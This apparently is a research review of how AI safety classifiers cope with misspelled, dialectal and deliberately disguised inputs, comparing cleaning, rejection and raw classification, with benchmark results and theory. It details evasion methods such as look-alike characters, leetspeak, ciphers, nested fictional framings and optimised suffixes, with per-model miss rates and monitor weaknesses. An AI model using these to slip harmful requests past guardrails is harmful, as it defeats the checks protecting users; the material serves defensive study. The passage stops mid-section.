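# Noisy and adversarially corrupted inputs to AI safety classifiers: clean, reject or read as they are

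## What are the three ways to treat a corrupted input?

A safety classifier, or guardrail model, labels text, images or sound as safe or unsafe for another AI system, called the protected model. The protected model may be a chatbot, an image generator or an agent that uses software for someone. The classifier screens its inputs, its outputs, or both. Much of the material that a classifier receives in daily use is misspelled, partly in another language, badly copied from a scanned page, or deliberately disguised to avoid detection.

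An operator can clean a corrupted input, reject it, or classify it as it arrives (raw processing). Cleaning means changing the input before classification to undo the corruption. Rejection, also called abstention, means giving no safe or unsafe label and instead blocking the message, asking the sender to try again, or passing the case to a reviewer.

### How a message becomes a decision

Most classifiers run before or after the protected model. *SoK*, a survey of guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), adds a third option, which is to run inside the model while it computes. It describes the check as a function with two outputs, allow and block. If the check blocks, the user gets a stock refusal instead of the reply.

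Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The reply classifier updated its score after every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system cut the reply off if the score passed a threshold. But a reply can look harmless on its own if the prompt has set up a code for it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, therefore replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first and then the growing reply together with the prompt.

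Many text classifiers are language models fine-tuned for the task, and they answer in words. *DARWIN* (2026), a paper on guardrails and automated attacks, describes how it turned those answers into verdicts. It used the label "safe" or "unsafe" from Meta's Llama Guard 3 and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from Google's ShieldGemma.

A bare word leaves an operator nothing to adjust. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for local language use, recovers a score from the probability that the model gave to its first token. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, which describes their own guardrail platform, build the whole decision on that quantity. If $z_{\text{safe}}$ and $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two words, then

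$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

and the system labels the message unsafe when $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is at least some threshold $\tau$. A lower threshold catches more borderline cases and flags more harmless ones.

Suppose a classifier gives an unsafe message a raw score of 3 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", which makes the probability that it is unsafe 0.88. If misspelling the message lowers the "unsafe" score to 0.5 and leaves the "safe" score unchanged, the probability falls to 0.38. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would then let the message through, while a fixed threshold of 0.3 would still stop it.

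### Where corruption comes from and what it changes

Corruption here means any change that makes an input differ from its well-formed version. The term doesn't imply that the writer is at fault. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) note in their survey, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, that sociolinguists reject even "misspelling" as prejudiced and speak instead of spelling variation, which people use to signal a region or group, or to avoid a censor.

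The corruption discussed here happens while the classifier is in use, after training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls attacks of this kind evasion and separates them from poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. None of the three treatments addresses poisoning, which needs other remedies.

Corruption can be accidental, incidental or deliberate, depending on its source. Accidental corruption includes typos, errors from scanning and speech-recognition software, and damage from image compression. Incidental corruption comes from how people ordinarily write or format text, such as dialect, mixed languages, missing accents and odd line breaks. Deliberate corruption is meant to change the classifier's label. Each type can affect the input at several levels.

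| What changes | Accidental | Incidental | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | neighbouring-key slips, misread letters in a scan | accents or punctuation left out | look-alike characters, ciphers |
| Words | words run together, a misheard word | dialect vocabulary, two languages in one message | code words, synonyms for telling terms |
| Meaning | a slip that happens to make another real word | local idiom that outsiders misread | veiled phrasing, a harmful request inside a story |
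| Pixels or sound | compression, background noise | unusual lighting, a regional accent | small changes computed to mislead |

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 272 studies of prompt security in *SoK* and sorted deliberate changes to a prompt in a similar way, into obfuscation and encoding, word substitution, splitting a request into innocent-looking parts, and hiding intent. The changes in the lower rows of the table are harder to clean, since a request that hides its intent may contain no misspellings.

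Incidental corruption should have its own column because it affects filters differently from random noise. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to rewrite prompts for image generators in five English dialects, then ran safety filters on both versions. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English and 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English, but it flagged fewer in Jamaican English than in the standard version. OpenAI's moderation service missed somewhat more harmful content in Jamaican English than in standard American English. As a control, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until the text's internal representation had shifted as far as it had with the dialect, but the typos did not reproduce the effect. The filters were responding to features of the dialect, many of which a spelling corrector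 designed for typos would leave in place.

A classifier receives only the characters of an input, and the same swapped letter may be a typo or a deliberate test of the filter. The operator therefore has to choose a treatment without knowing which kind of corruption the input contains, and this is most of what makes the choice difficult.

### Two messages, three treatments

Someone whose program has stopped responding might send the harmless message "how do i kil a procces thats frozn". A second message asks for instructions for building a weapon, and its sender has replaced letters in the words that reveal the request with look-alike characters from another alphabet.

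Cleaning would ideally restore both. A spelling corrector turns the first into "How do I kill a process that's frozen?", and a table of look-alikes turns the second back into plain text, which the classifier can flag as it would the original. Using the table is an example of normalisation, which is cleaning by fixed rules. A learned denoiser (or purifier) instead uses a trained model to estimate the clean input, or its clean internal representation, from the corrupted one.

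Both kinds of cleaning can go wrong. The spelling corrector has just put the word "kill" into a harmless message, and a crude classifier may treat that as a sign of harm. The corrector may also guess the wrong word. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, explains that a missing dot can change an Arabic word's meaning, and that silently correcting a word with several plausible corrections can change the request. The model's developers built 10,000 prompts around such misspellings to teach it to ask for clarification when a guess could mislead, but left them out of the final training run. Sometimes there is no single correct form, as with "labor" and "labour", an example from Sperduti and Moreo, who also warn that normalisation can remove dialect that carries information. A table of look-alikes helps with the disguised message only if it lists the characters that the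 sender used.

If only the classifier gets the cleaned copy of the input, the protected model answers a text that the classifier never examined. If both get it, cleaning errors can also affect the user's answer. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists input modification as a separate stage of defence from the input guard, because rewriting a prompt to protect the model is a different job from deciding whether to block it.

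A system that rejects corrupted inputs holds back both messages if something marks them as unreadable or doubtful. The person with the frozen program has to type the question again, and may give up. The weapon-seeker gets no instructions, but learns that this disguise attracted attention and can try another.

What counts as doubtful is a design choice. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guardrail for Bangla in several scripts, uses two thresholds. It refuses a prompt when the unsafe probability reaches 0.43. Otherwise it sends the prompt to review when its uncertainty, defined as one minus the probability of the likeliest label, reaches 0.45, and it allows the rest. The review option only works with more than two labels. If the only labels were "safe" and "unsafe", any prompt below 0.43 for unsafe would be above 0.57 for safe, so its uncertainty would be below 0.43 and it would never go to review.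 The rule can also miss corrupted input, because a garbled message that gets a confident "safe" is allowed without review.

The reviewer can be a person or another classifier. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open guardrail model, suggests blocking high-confidence cases automatically and sending less certain ones to a larger classifier or a human queue. Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that uses little compute in front of one that uses more, and escalated about 10% of traffic. Since a flag at the first stage only delays the user, the first classifier could flag freely.

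Raw processing gives both messages to the classifier unchanged. A good classifier may handle "kil" and "procces" as easily as a human reader does, and pass the question. The look-alike characters are harder, because they can break a familiar word into fragments that rarely appeared in the training data, and the classifier may then label the weapon request safe. It may also flag both messages, if it has learned that strange spelling tends to accompany unsafe content. A developer can still prepare the classifier for corruption by adding corrupted examples to the training data, which Sperduti and Moreo list as data augmentation among the main remedies for misspelling.

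Wang and colleagues count an attack on a guarded system as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the protected model still produces something harmful. This limits how heavily a sender can disguise an input, because the protected model, which is often larger and more capable than the guardrail, must still be able to read it.

### Error rates and thresholds

A classifier's false negative rate is the share of unsafe inputs it passes as safe, and its false positive rate is the share of safe inputs it flags as unsafe. Letting the weapon request through is a false negative, and blocking the frozen program is a false positive. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, reports both rates for 18 guardrail models because a model can lower one by letting the other rise. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced models, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe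 ones.

The detection rate alone is especially misleading for corrupted inputs, because a classifier that flags everything misspelled will catch every misspelled attack but also flag harmless misspelled prompts. To avoid this problem, Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the same kinds of typo, camouflage and cipher to 100 safe prompts and 100 unsafe ones.

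Both rates depend on the threshold, so researchers often prefer a summary that does not. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case (here, an unsafe input) above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The measure is useful for comparing detectors but is a poor guide to how one will behave in use. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that look for danger in the internal activations of AI agents. These monitors are related to safety classifiers but are not guardrail models. One had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Its good average ranking did not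 show how well it would work at the very high scores where the alarm would sound. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) makes the general case for testing detectors at the operating point they will have in use.

That operating point usually comes from a limit on false positives. Most traffic is harmless, so even a 1% false positive rate means that a service with a million safe messages a day wrongly flags 10,000 of them. The usual method is to collect safe inputs, pick the threshold that flags only the permitted share, and report how many unsafe inputs the classifier catches at that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs at a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. *DecipherGuard* (2025) did the same for a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a text, and a limit of 1% on safe prompts gave a threshold of 106. *Beyond Red-Teaming*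 (2026) instead gives one threshold that maximises the sum of the success rates on unsafe and safe inputs, and another low enough to catch every harmful example on record.

A threshold set to limit false alarms is reliable only for inputs like the ones used to set it. If the safe sample is clean text and the safe traffic is full of typos, the real false alarm rate may be quite different. In Gao's agent tests, thresholds intended for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on new cases, even though no one had corrupted the inputs. Setting a threshold also requires enough safe examples. By Gao's formula, an operator who wants 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false alarms within 5% needs at least 59 independent safe cases. A 0.1% limit requires at least 2,995, and few collections of corrupted but harmless messages are that large.

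### Random noise, fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Random noise does not depend on the classifier. A typo is as likely to damage a harmless word as one that signals harm, so an average over many typos is a fair description of the noise. A fixed attack is deliberate, but it applies the same change to every message however the classifier responds. An adaptive attacker knows the defence or can probe it, and chooses the corruption to get around it.

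The same typos can fall into any of these categories. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of general decision models rather than safety classifiers, first scattered random keyboard errors over 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, then separately counted the fewest deliberately chosen typos needed to change a decision. Letting an attacker choose is enough to make a large difference. If each of ten disguises has a one-in-ten chance of getting through, and the chances are independent, someone who can try all ten on one message succeeds about 65% of the time. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) found a large gap when it tested Laya, one of the decision models in that audit, with a cleaning step in front of it. The average attack string still worked on 18% of items, while an attacker who picked the best of 34 strings for each item succeeded on 84%.

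Hong and colleagues call access black-box when the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, gray-box when the attacker also sees limited signals such as probabilities, and white-box when the attacker has the model's parameters. Anyone with an account on a public chatbot has black-box access, which is enough for trial and error. Cunningham and colleagues expect adversaries to develop new attacks against any defence that has worked, so a treatment's record against known corruptions is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones. A better test is a held-out attack, a kind that nobody used in building or training the defence.

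## How well do safety classifiers cope with corrupted input as it arrives?

If a classifier read corrupted text as accurately as clean text, corrupted inputs would not need to be cleaned or rejected. Reading inputs as they arrive is therefore the baseline for cleaning and rejection, and its failures determine how much those two treatments can fix.

### The Joint Research Centre study

Bassani and Sanchez, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, measured those failures in 15 models. Thirteen were guardrail models from Meta, IBM, Google, Nvidia and an academic group. The other two were versions of Mistral 7B, a general-purpose language model, set up as moderators. The unsafe prompts came from SimpleSafetyTests, a public set of 100 plainly dangerous requests, and 100 safe prompts served as a control.

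For typos and disguises, the researchers altered only the important words in each prompt, which they identified with a keyword extractor. They put one typo in each keyword by dropping, adding, replacing or swapping characters, and drew the wrong letters from neighbouring keys. The six disguises included leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols. The researchers also encoded prompts with three well-known ciphers, and rewrote the unsafe prompts in veiled language by hand because automatic rewriting often changed the meaning. Because the typos were only in keywords, the typo results measure how classifiers handle something between random noise and an attack.

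The table compares Llama Guard 3 8B with IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B. Llama Guard 3 8B accounted for 56% of guardrail downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early 2025. In the "worst" rows, an attacker picks whichever variant works best on each prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Llama Guard: unsafe missed | Llama Guard: safe flagged | Granite Guardian: unsafe missed | Granite Guardian: safe flagged |
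|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Typos, range over five kinds | 6–13% | 0–2% | 1–4% | 10–27% |
| Worst typo for each prompt | 20% | – | 5% | – |
| Leetspeak | 10% | 21% | 0% | 92% |
| Worst disguise for each prompt | 32% | – | 4% | – |
| Ciphers, range over three | 71–100% | 0–48% | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Veiled language | 32% | – | 6% | – |

The eleven models outside the Granite family missed 20% to 56% of unsafe prompts with the worst typo for each prompt, and 30% to 69% with the worst disguise. Llama Guard was one of the better of these models.

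Granite Guardian seems to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of danger. It flagged 92 of 100 harmless requests written in leetspeak, so its results on unsafe prompts alone make it look better at handling corrupted input than it is. Bassani and Sanchez suspect that the Granite models learned this in training. But when the only change was extra spaces between letters, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B did as well as on clean text, missing 1% of unsafe prompts and flagging no safe ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tests how chat models handle encoded prompts, also uses harmless requests as a control, pairing each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same theme.

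An attacker who chose the best of the three ciphers for each prompt got every unsafe prompt past 12 of the 15 models. The other three models did better mostly by flagging whatever they could not read. For instance, Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged every prompt, safe or unsafe, in two of the ciphers. In the third, it flagged 57% of unsafe prompts and 29% of safe ones, which is a little better than guessing but not useful in practice.

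Whether a missed cipher does harm depends on whether the protected model can decode it. Bassani and Sanchez expect most large language models to decode such messages, but smaller ones often fail. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) describes Mistral 7B answering an encoded request for ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*, and Gemma 3 4B answering one about making chemicals with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party.

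The study also covered attacks that add text to a prompt instead of altering it. One was a published template that wraps a request in nested fictional scenes. The four Granite models missed at most 2% of the unsafe requests wrapped this way, but they also flagged most of the safe ones, which suggested that they had seen the template before. The researchers then reworded the template but kept its logic. With the most effective scene for each request, misses rose to between 29% and 98%, depending on the model. An automated search for misleading suffixes needed only one added token to fool the 15 models 44.5% of the time on average. That search uses the model's internal gradients, so it requires more access than an ordinary user has.

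With 100 prompts, a measured miss rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 13% to 29%. All the prompts were in English, most of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the study left out commercial moderation services. The unsafe prompts were also blatant, and Bassani and Sanchez warn that more deceptive ones could produce more misses. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models fail than that any model is robust.

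### Why a small edit is a large change for the model

Most language models read text as tokens rather than letters. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has entries for common words but builds rarer words from fragments. "Doctor" is often a single token, but the typo "doctro" may be split into pieces such as "doc" and "tro", from which the model has to work out what the writer meant. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, found that those which keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those which use smaller units.

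Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, counted how many tokens an edit disturbed across five families of tokenisers. Corrupting 10% of a text's characters disturbed six to ten times as many tokens as deleting 10% of its words. Part of that gap arises because a text has several times as many characters as words, so the 10% character corruption involved more edits. But a single changed character also altered more tokens (2.7 to 3.7) than a single deleted word (1.0 to 1.7).

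The damage to performance followed the same pattern. Tao and colleagues tested nine embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors so software can compare their meanings. The models kept 87% to 89% of their clean score when 10% of words were deleted, but only 51% to 63% when 10% of characters were replaced. Scores varied more between models under character noise, and models that shared a tokeniser reacted more alike than those that didn't. One guardrail's tolerance of typos is therefore a poor guide to another's if they use different tokenisers.

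If tokenisation is to blame, a model that reads one character at a time should lose less accuracy. Tao and colleagues trained one such model and three ordinary ones in the same way. At 10% character noise, the character-level model kept 70% of its clean score, while the others kept 49% to 55%. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) compared BERT, a text model, with a model that reads text as an image, on two standard language tasks with a typo rate of 40%. The typos broke words into more pieces, which made BERT's inputs about 30% longer, and BERT lost 20.4% and 23.7% of its clean accuracy on the two tasks. The image-based model lost 3.5% and 7.2%. Both studies made these comparisons on general language models, not safety classifiers.

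Tokenisation is only part of the explanation. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that even typos that left the number of tokens unchanged rotated the model's internal representation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. About ten tokens later, the disturbance had dropped below 15% of its original size.

That mattered a great deal for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, as Gao's monitors do. The probe in this experiment looked for malicious prompts by reading a single position at the end of the user's message. At a 1% false positive rate, about three ordinary slips per message, such as a wrong key in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark, cut its detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

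The disturbance fades quickly, so David and colleagues could mostly avoid it by applying the probe later in the text. Placing the probe on a short fixed text added after the user's message cut the loss from 12 points to 0.6, while retraining it on noisy examples left a loss of 3.7 points. Typos spread through the whole message were harder to avoid. With a typo in every second word, even probes that pooled many positions, by attention or by taking the maximum, lost about 3.8 points. Guardrail models that place instructions between the user's message and the verdict may already get some of the benefit of a later reading position, but the experiment covered only probes.

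### Training on noisy text

Developers can choose the corrupted examples that they add to the training data in two main ways. Suppose $x$ is a training message, $y$ its label, $f_\theta$ the classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Noise augmentation draws a random corruption $t$, applies it to the message and keeps the label:

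$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\ell(f_\theta(t(x)),\,y)\big]$$

Adversarial training instead looks for the corruption in some permitted set $T$ that hurts the classifier most:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{t \in T}\, \ell(f_\theta(t(x)),\,y)\Big]$$

The classifier learns to handle typical noise in the first case and the worst noise the search can find in the second. The worst noise is closer to what an attacker would send, but finding it takes far more compute. Both methods include clean messages, usually by letting $t$ sometimes leave the text unchanged. Both also need corrupted examples of safe and unsafe messages, because if only the unsafe ones are noisy, the classifier may learn to treat noise as a sign of danger, as the Granite models seem to have done with leetspeak.

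Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2024) made an early attempt at this for chatbot safety in *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks*. They wanted a small classifier to withstand suffix attacks, but a full search took 61 to 102 seconds for each suffix. So they built two sets of training data that were faster to generate, which they called Bot Adversarial Noisy Dialogue. For the first, they appended random strings to messages, which took under a tenth of a second each. For the second, they ran one round of the attack's search and kept the most promising results, which took about two seconds each.

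Training on noisy text helped a lot against the same kind of noise. Random suffixes cut the ordinary classifier's average F1, which combines the share of unsafe messages it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, from 73.9 to 60.4. The version trained on random suffixes only dropped from 73.5 to 73.4, and its F1 on clean text was less than half a point below the ordinary classifier's. An older safety classifier in the same test dropped from 70.5 to 47.2.

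The training also carried over to fully optimised suffixes. Without a classifier, such attacks succeeded against the language model Falcon 44.9% of the time. The classifier trained on random strings reduced that to about 1.3%, and the one trained on the single-round search reduced it to zero. These figures overstate the protection, because the requests came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts that had also supplied training examples. All the requests were harmful, so the test could not measure false alarms. A suffix also leaves the request intact, whereas a typo in a keyword damages the words that the classifier depends on. Kim, Derakhshan and Harris suggest trying noise in other positions next.

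The benefits look more modest for typos. After Tao and colleagues trained an embedding model on character noise, it kept 59% of its clean score at 10% noise, up from 52%. The same training did not help with missing words. Training a 7-billion-parameter language model on noisy examples of a sentiment task raised its accuracy by 5 points at 10% noise and 19 points at 30%, with no loss on clean text.

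Guardrail developers have since adopted the method. The software company ServiceNow trained *AprielGuard* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter guardrail, on data with typos, random character noise, leetspeak, paraphrases and reordered sentences.

### Newer guardrail models

Many comparisons of current guardrails provide little evidence of how they handle corrupted input. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tested recent models on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets without adding noise. One dataset consists of real messages to a chatbot, which presumably include some typos, but the benchmark does not report separate scores for messages with typos.

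Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) ran a more useful test for this purpose in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, which presents a small guardrail for Russian and English. They applied eight changes, such as random capitals, inserted symbols, Latin spelling and informal rewording, to 345 harmful and 450 harmless requests in Russian, then ran 15 guardrails on the results. The table shows six of the guardrails.

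| Guardrail | Unsafe missed, clean | Unsafe missed, corrupted | Safe flagged, clean | Safe flagged, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6B) | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety (4B) | 10% | 16% | 9% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

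Misses rose in 12 of the 15 models, by 6 to 19 percentage points. The three exceptions were all Llama Guard models, which missed fewer harmful requests once the text was corrupted. They also flagged more harmless ones, so they were probably again responding to the strangeness of the text. The comparison is less exact for false alarms than for misses, because the clean set included thousands of additional harmless requests. Only HiveTraceGuard-Pro has a comparison on the same requests before and after corruption. Its misses rose from 4.1% to 12.3% and its false alarms from 5.3% to 13.9%.

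Oblakov and colleagues built the test and consulted it while developing their own model, which probably raised that model's score. The other 14 models did not have that advantage, and the better ones still did reasonably well. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B missed 15% of corrupted harmful requests and wrongly flagged 5% of corrupted harmless ones. The test used fixed changes and did not include an attacker who adapts to the classifier.

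HiveTraceGuard-Pro is also a useful example of noise augmentation because its developers reported what went wrong. About 39,000 of its 464,000 training examples came from a dedicated augmentation step that applied eight kinds of corruption to both safe and unsafe messages. These did not include all-lowercase text, informal rewording or all-capitals text. The classifier still coped well with all-lowercase text, missing 4.6% of harmful requests, but it missed 30.7% after informal rewording. It also wrongly flagged 17.3% of harmless requests written in all capitals, which would be a nuisance in ordinary use because many people type that way.

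People writing in Russian often leave the keyboard set to English by accident, which replaces each letter with the Latin character on the same key. An early version of the model had trained on this error, but its training data mapped a few letters differently from the test. It missed 67.5% of harmful requests containing the error. After the developers aligned the two mappings and rebalanced the noisy examples, the miss rate was 12.5%. They had also made other changes, so the mapping may not account for all of the improvement. But the result suggests that a classifier can learn one particular corruption without learning to handle corrupted text in general.

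The developers then tried six more rounds of added data and one change of training objective, but whatever reduced misses on corrupted text tended to raise false alarms, and vice versa. One round aimed at false alarms lowered them from 26.2% to 22.2% on wrong-keyboard text, but misses on corrupted harmful requests rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, and they dropped it.

All of those experiments used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so its size may have limited performance. Results for the Qwen3Guard family suggest that size matters. The 0.6-billion-parameter version missed 21% of corrupted harmful requests and flagged 12% of corrupted harmless ones, while the 8-billion version missed 15% and flagged 5%. But larger models are not always better. A 32-billion-parameter model that Oblakov and colleagues tried to use as a teacher for theirs flagged 82.7% of harmless wrong-keyboard messages, while the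 small model flagged 25.3% of the same messages.

A warning in the prompt can also help a general-purpose language model moderate disguised text, without any training. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests moderation of Chinese text in which writers have disguised characters by splitting them into components or swapping in look-alikes from other scripts. For models in the Intern family, a prompt that mentioned such disguises raised the benchmark's conditional accuracy from 67.0 to 78.0 on split characters and from 54.8 to 63.0 on look-alikes. The warning did not help reliably when the models received the text as an image.

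## Can cleaning help if it adds no information?

Even guardrails trained on noisy text miss more harmful requests when the text is corrupted, so an operator may prefer to repair the text before the classifier reads it. Cleaning often helps because real classifiers use only part of the information in the raw input. It can't add information about whether a message is harmful, because the cleaner works from the same characters that the classifier would have received. A theorem in information theory proves this limit.

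### The data processing inequality

Let $Y$ be the true label of a message, $X$ the raw message and $Z$ the cleaned copy. The cleaner computes $Z$ from $X$ alone, so someone who already has $X$ learns nothing more about $Y$ from seeing $Z$. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much the message reduces uncertainty about the label. According to the data processing inequality, cleaning can't increase it:

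$$I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

A similar result holds for errors. An ideal classifier, or Bayes classifier, uses the exact probability of each label for every input and picks the more likely label. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that with two labels, an ideal classifier makes at least as many errors on cleaned inputs as on raw ones. Intuitively, a classifier with the raw input could always run the cleaner itself.

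Cleaning can make an ideal classifier worse. Suppose 100 people send the same ambiguous question, 70 in plain spelling and 30 with disguised keywords. Ten of the plain messages and 20 of the disguised ones are harmful. With the raw text, the best policy is to pass the plain messages and flag the disguised ones, which makes 20 errors. After cleaning, all 100 messages look the same. Since only 30 are harmful, the best policy is to pass everything, which makes 30 errors. But if only five of the disguised messages had been harmful, the ideal classifier would have passed both groups even without cleaning, and cleaning would have added no errors.

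The inequality assumes that the cleaner receives only the message. A cleaner that also receives the earlier conversation has more evidence, so it might add information. A dictionary or language model inside the cleaner doesn't count as extra evidence, because an ideal classifier already incorporates everything such tools could contribute. Cleaning can still help a real classifier, which lacks some of that knowledge.

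### When labelled examples are scarce

Turgeman and Tirer asked whether cleaning could still help a nearly ideal classifier. Their model has two equally common classes, and each input is a list of $d$ numbers. One class has mean $\mu$ and the other has mean $-\mu$, with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. The separation $S = \lVert\mu\rVert^2/\sigma^2$ measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise.

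The ideal classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearer mean. Its error is $Q(\sqrt{S})$, where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. A real classifier must estimate the means, and the one in the model does so by averaging $N$ labelled examples from each class. This is a strong classifier for the problem because it has the same form as the ideal one, no unbiased estimate of the means is more precise, and its error approaches the ideal as $N$ grows.

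The cleaning step multiplies each input by a matrix that reduces it from $d$ numbers to $k$. The matrix preserves the full distance between the class means and discards $d-k$ directions that contain only noise. Training and test inputs both go through it. Without cleaning, the classifier's error is approximately

$$\hat{p}(d) = Q\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)\frac{1}{N} + \frac{d}{4S}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}}}\right)$$

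With cleaning, the same formula applies with $k$ in place of $d$. Reducing the dimension shrinks the denominator, which increases the argument of $Q$ and so lowers $Q$. Cleaning therefore lowers the approximate error for every finite $N$ and every separation above zero. The approximation is good only when $d$ and $k$ are both large. In simulations that cut 2,000 dimensions to 1,000, the measured gains closely matched the formula.

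The table shows the formula's results for $S = 4$ and a reduction from 1,000 dimensions to 100. The ideal error is $Q(2)$, or about 2.3%.

| Labelled examples per class | Error without cleaning | Error with cleaning | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.8% | 9.9% | 67% |
| 50 | 14.4% | 3.8% | 74% |
| 500 | 3.7% | 2.4% | 34% |
| 5,000 | 2.4% | 2.3% | 5% |

Cleaning helps because it makes the class means easier to estimate. With $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each dimension, the squared distance between an estimated mean and the true one averages $\sigma^2 d/N$. For $\sigma = 1$, 1,000 dimensions and 50 examples, that average is 20. If the squared length of the true mean is 4, the estimate is mostly noise. Cleaning that cuts the dimension to 100 reduces the average squared error to 2.

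The relative gain is small when the classifier has almost no examples and is close to guessing, and it vanishes as $N$ goes to infinity. It peaks in between, and Turgeman and Tirer prove that the peak is higher when the classes are better separated. This is a little surprising, since well-separated classes would seem to need less help. With the dimensions in the table, the largest reduction is about 75% for $S = 4$ and about 39% for $S = 1$. Under some conditions on $S$ and $N$, they also prove a gain for training sets with fewer examples of one class than the other, as is often the case in safety training data.

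The theorem is consistent with the inequality because the matrix encodes information that the classifier lacks. The matrix has to be built around the direction of $\mu$ to preserve the distance between the means. Turgeman and Tirer show how to learn that direction from unlabelled inputs, which vary more along it than along any other. In this model, once the direction is known, the labelled examples are needed only to determine which end belongs to which class, so they are enough to train a much better classifier.

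Text safety has a similar imbalance, with plenty of unlabelled ordinary writing but few labelled examples of harmful requests in any particular disguise. A cleaner could learn what normal text looks like from the ordinary writing, so the classifier wouldn't have to learn every disguise from the few labelled examples. This is only an analogy, though, because the proof covers a linear step on Gaussian data.

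### The image experiments

Turgeman and Tirer then tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They added the same level of Gaussian noise to the training and test images, then trained one network on the noisy images and another on denoised copies. The denoiser had been trained on 15,000 other images without labels.

Denoising cut the error from 71.1% to 63.3% with 1,000 training images, from 60.4% to 49.8% with 5,000, and from 35.8% to 33.8% with 35,000. The relative gain was largest at 5,000 images. The pattern was similar with heavier noise, where the error fell from 74.5% to 64.8% at 1,000 images and from 45.4% to 43.2% at 35,000.

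Denoising with 35,000 examples recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to noise, since the same kind of network had an error of about 10% when it trained on clean images. Turgeman and Tirer got similar results with a denoiser that learned from noisy images alone, so the denoiser didn't need to see clean images to help. They didn't test whether the raw classifier would have caught up if it had also learned from the unlabelled images.

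A different kind of processing gave larger gains. An encoder trained on unlabelled noisy images from the 100-category Mini-ImageNet dataset turned each picture into a list of 256 numbers. With 5,000 labelled images, a small classifier using those numbers had an error of 48.7%, while a standard network trained on the noisy pictures had an error of 80.0%. With 50,000 labelled images, the errors were 36.6% and 40.1%. The two classifiers had different designs, so the encoder may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that processing can be useful without producing a clean-looking image.

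### When the classifier can't read the input

A classifier may also fail because the information is in a form it can't use, however many examples it has. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, since unlimited computing power could recover it, but a reader with ordinary abilities can use almost none of it.

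Their measure of usable information depends on a family $\mathcal{V}$ of models that the reader is able to run:

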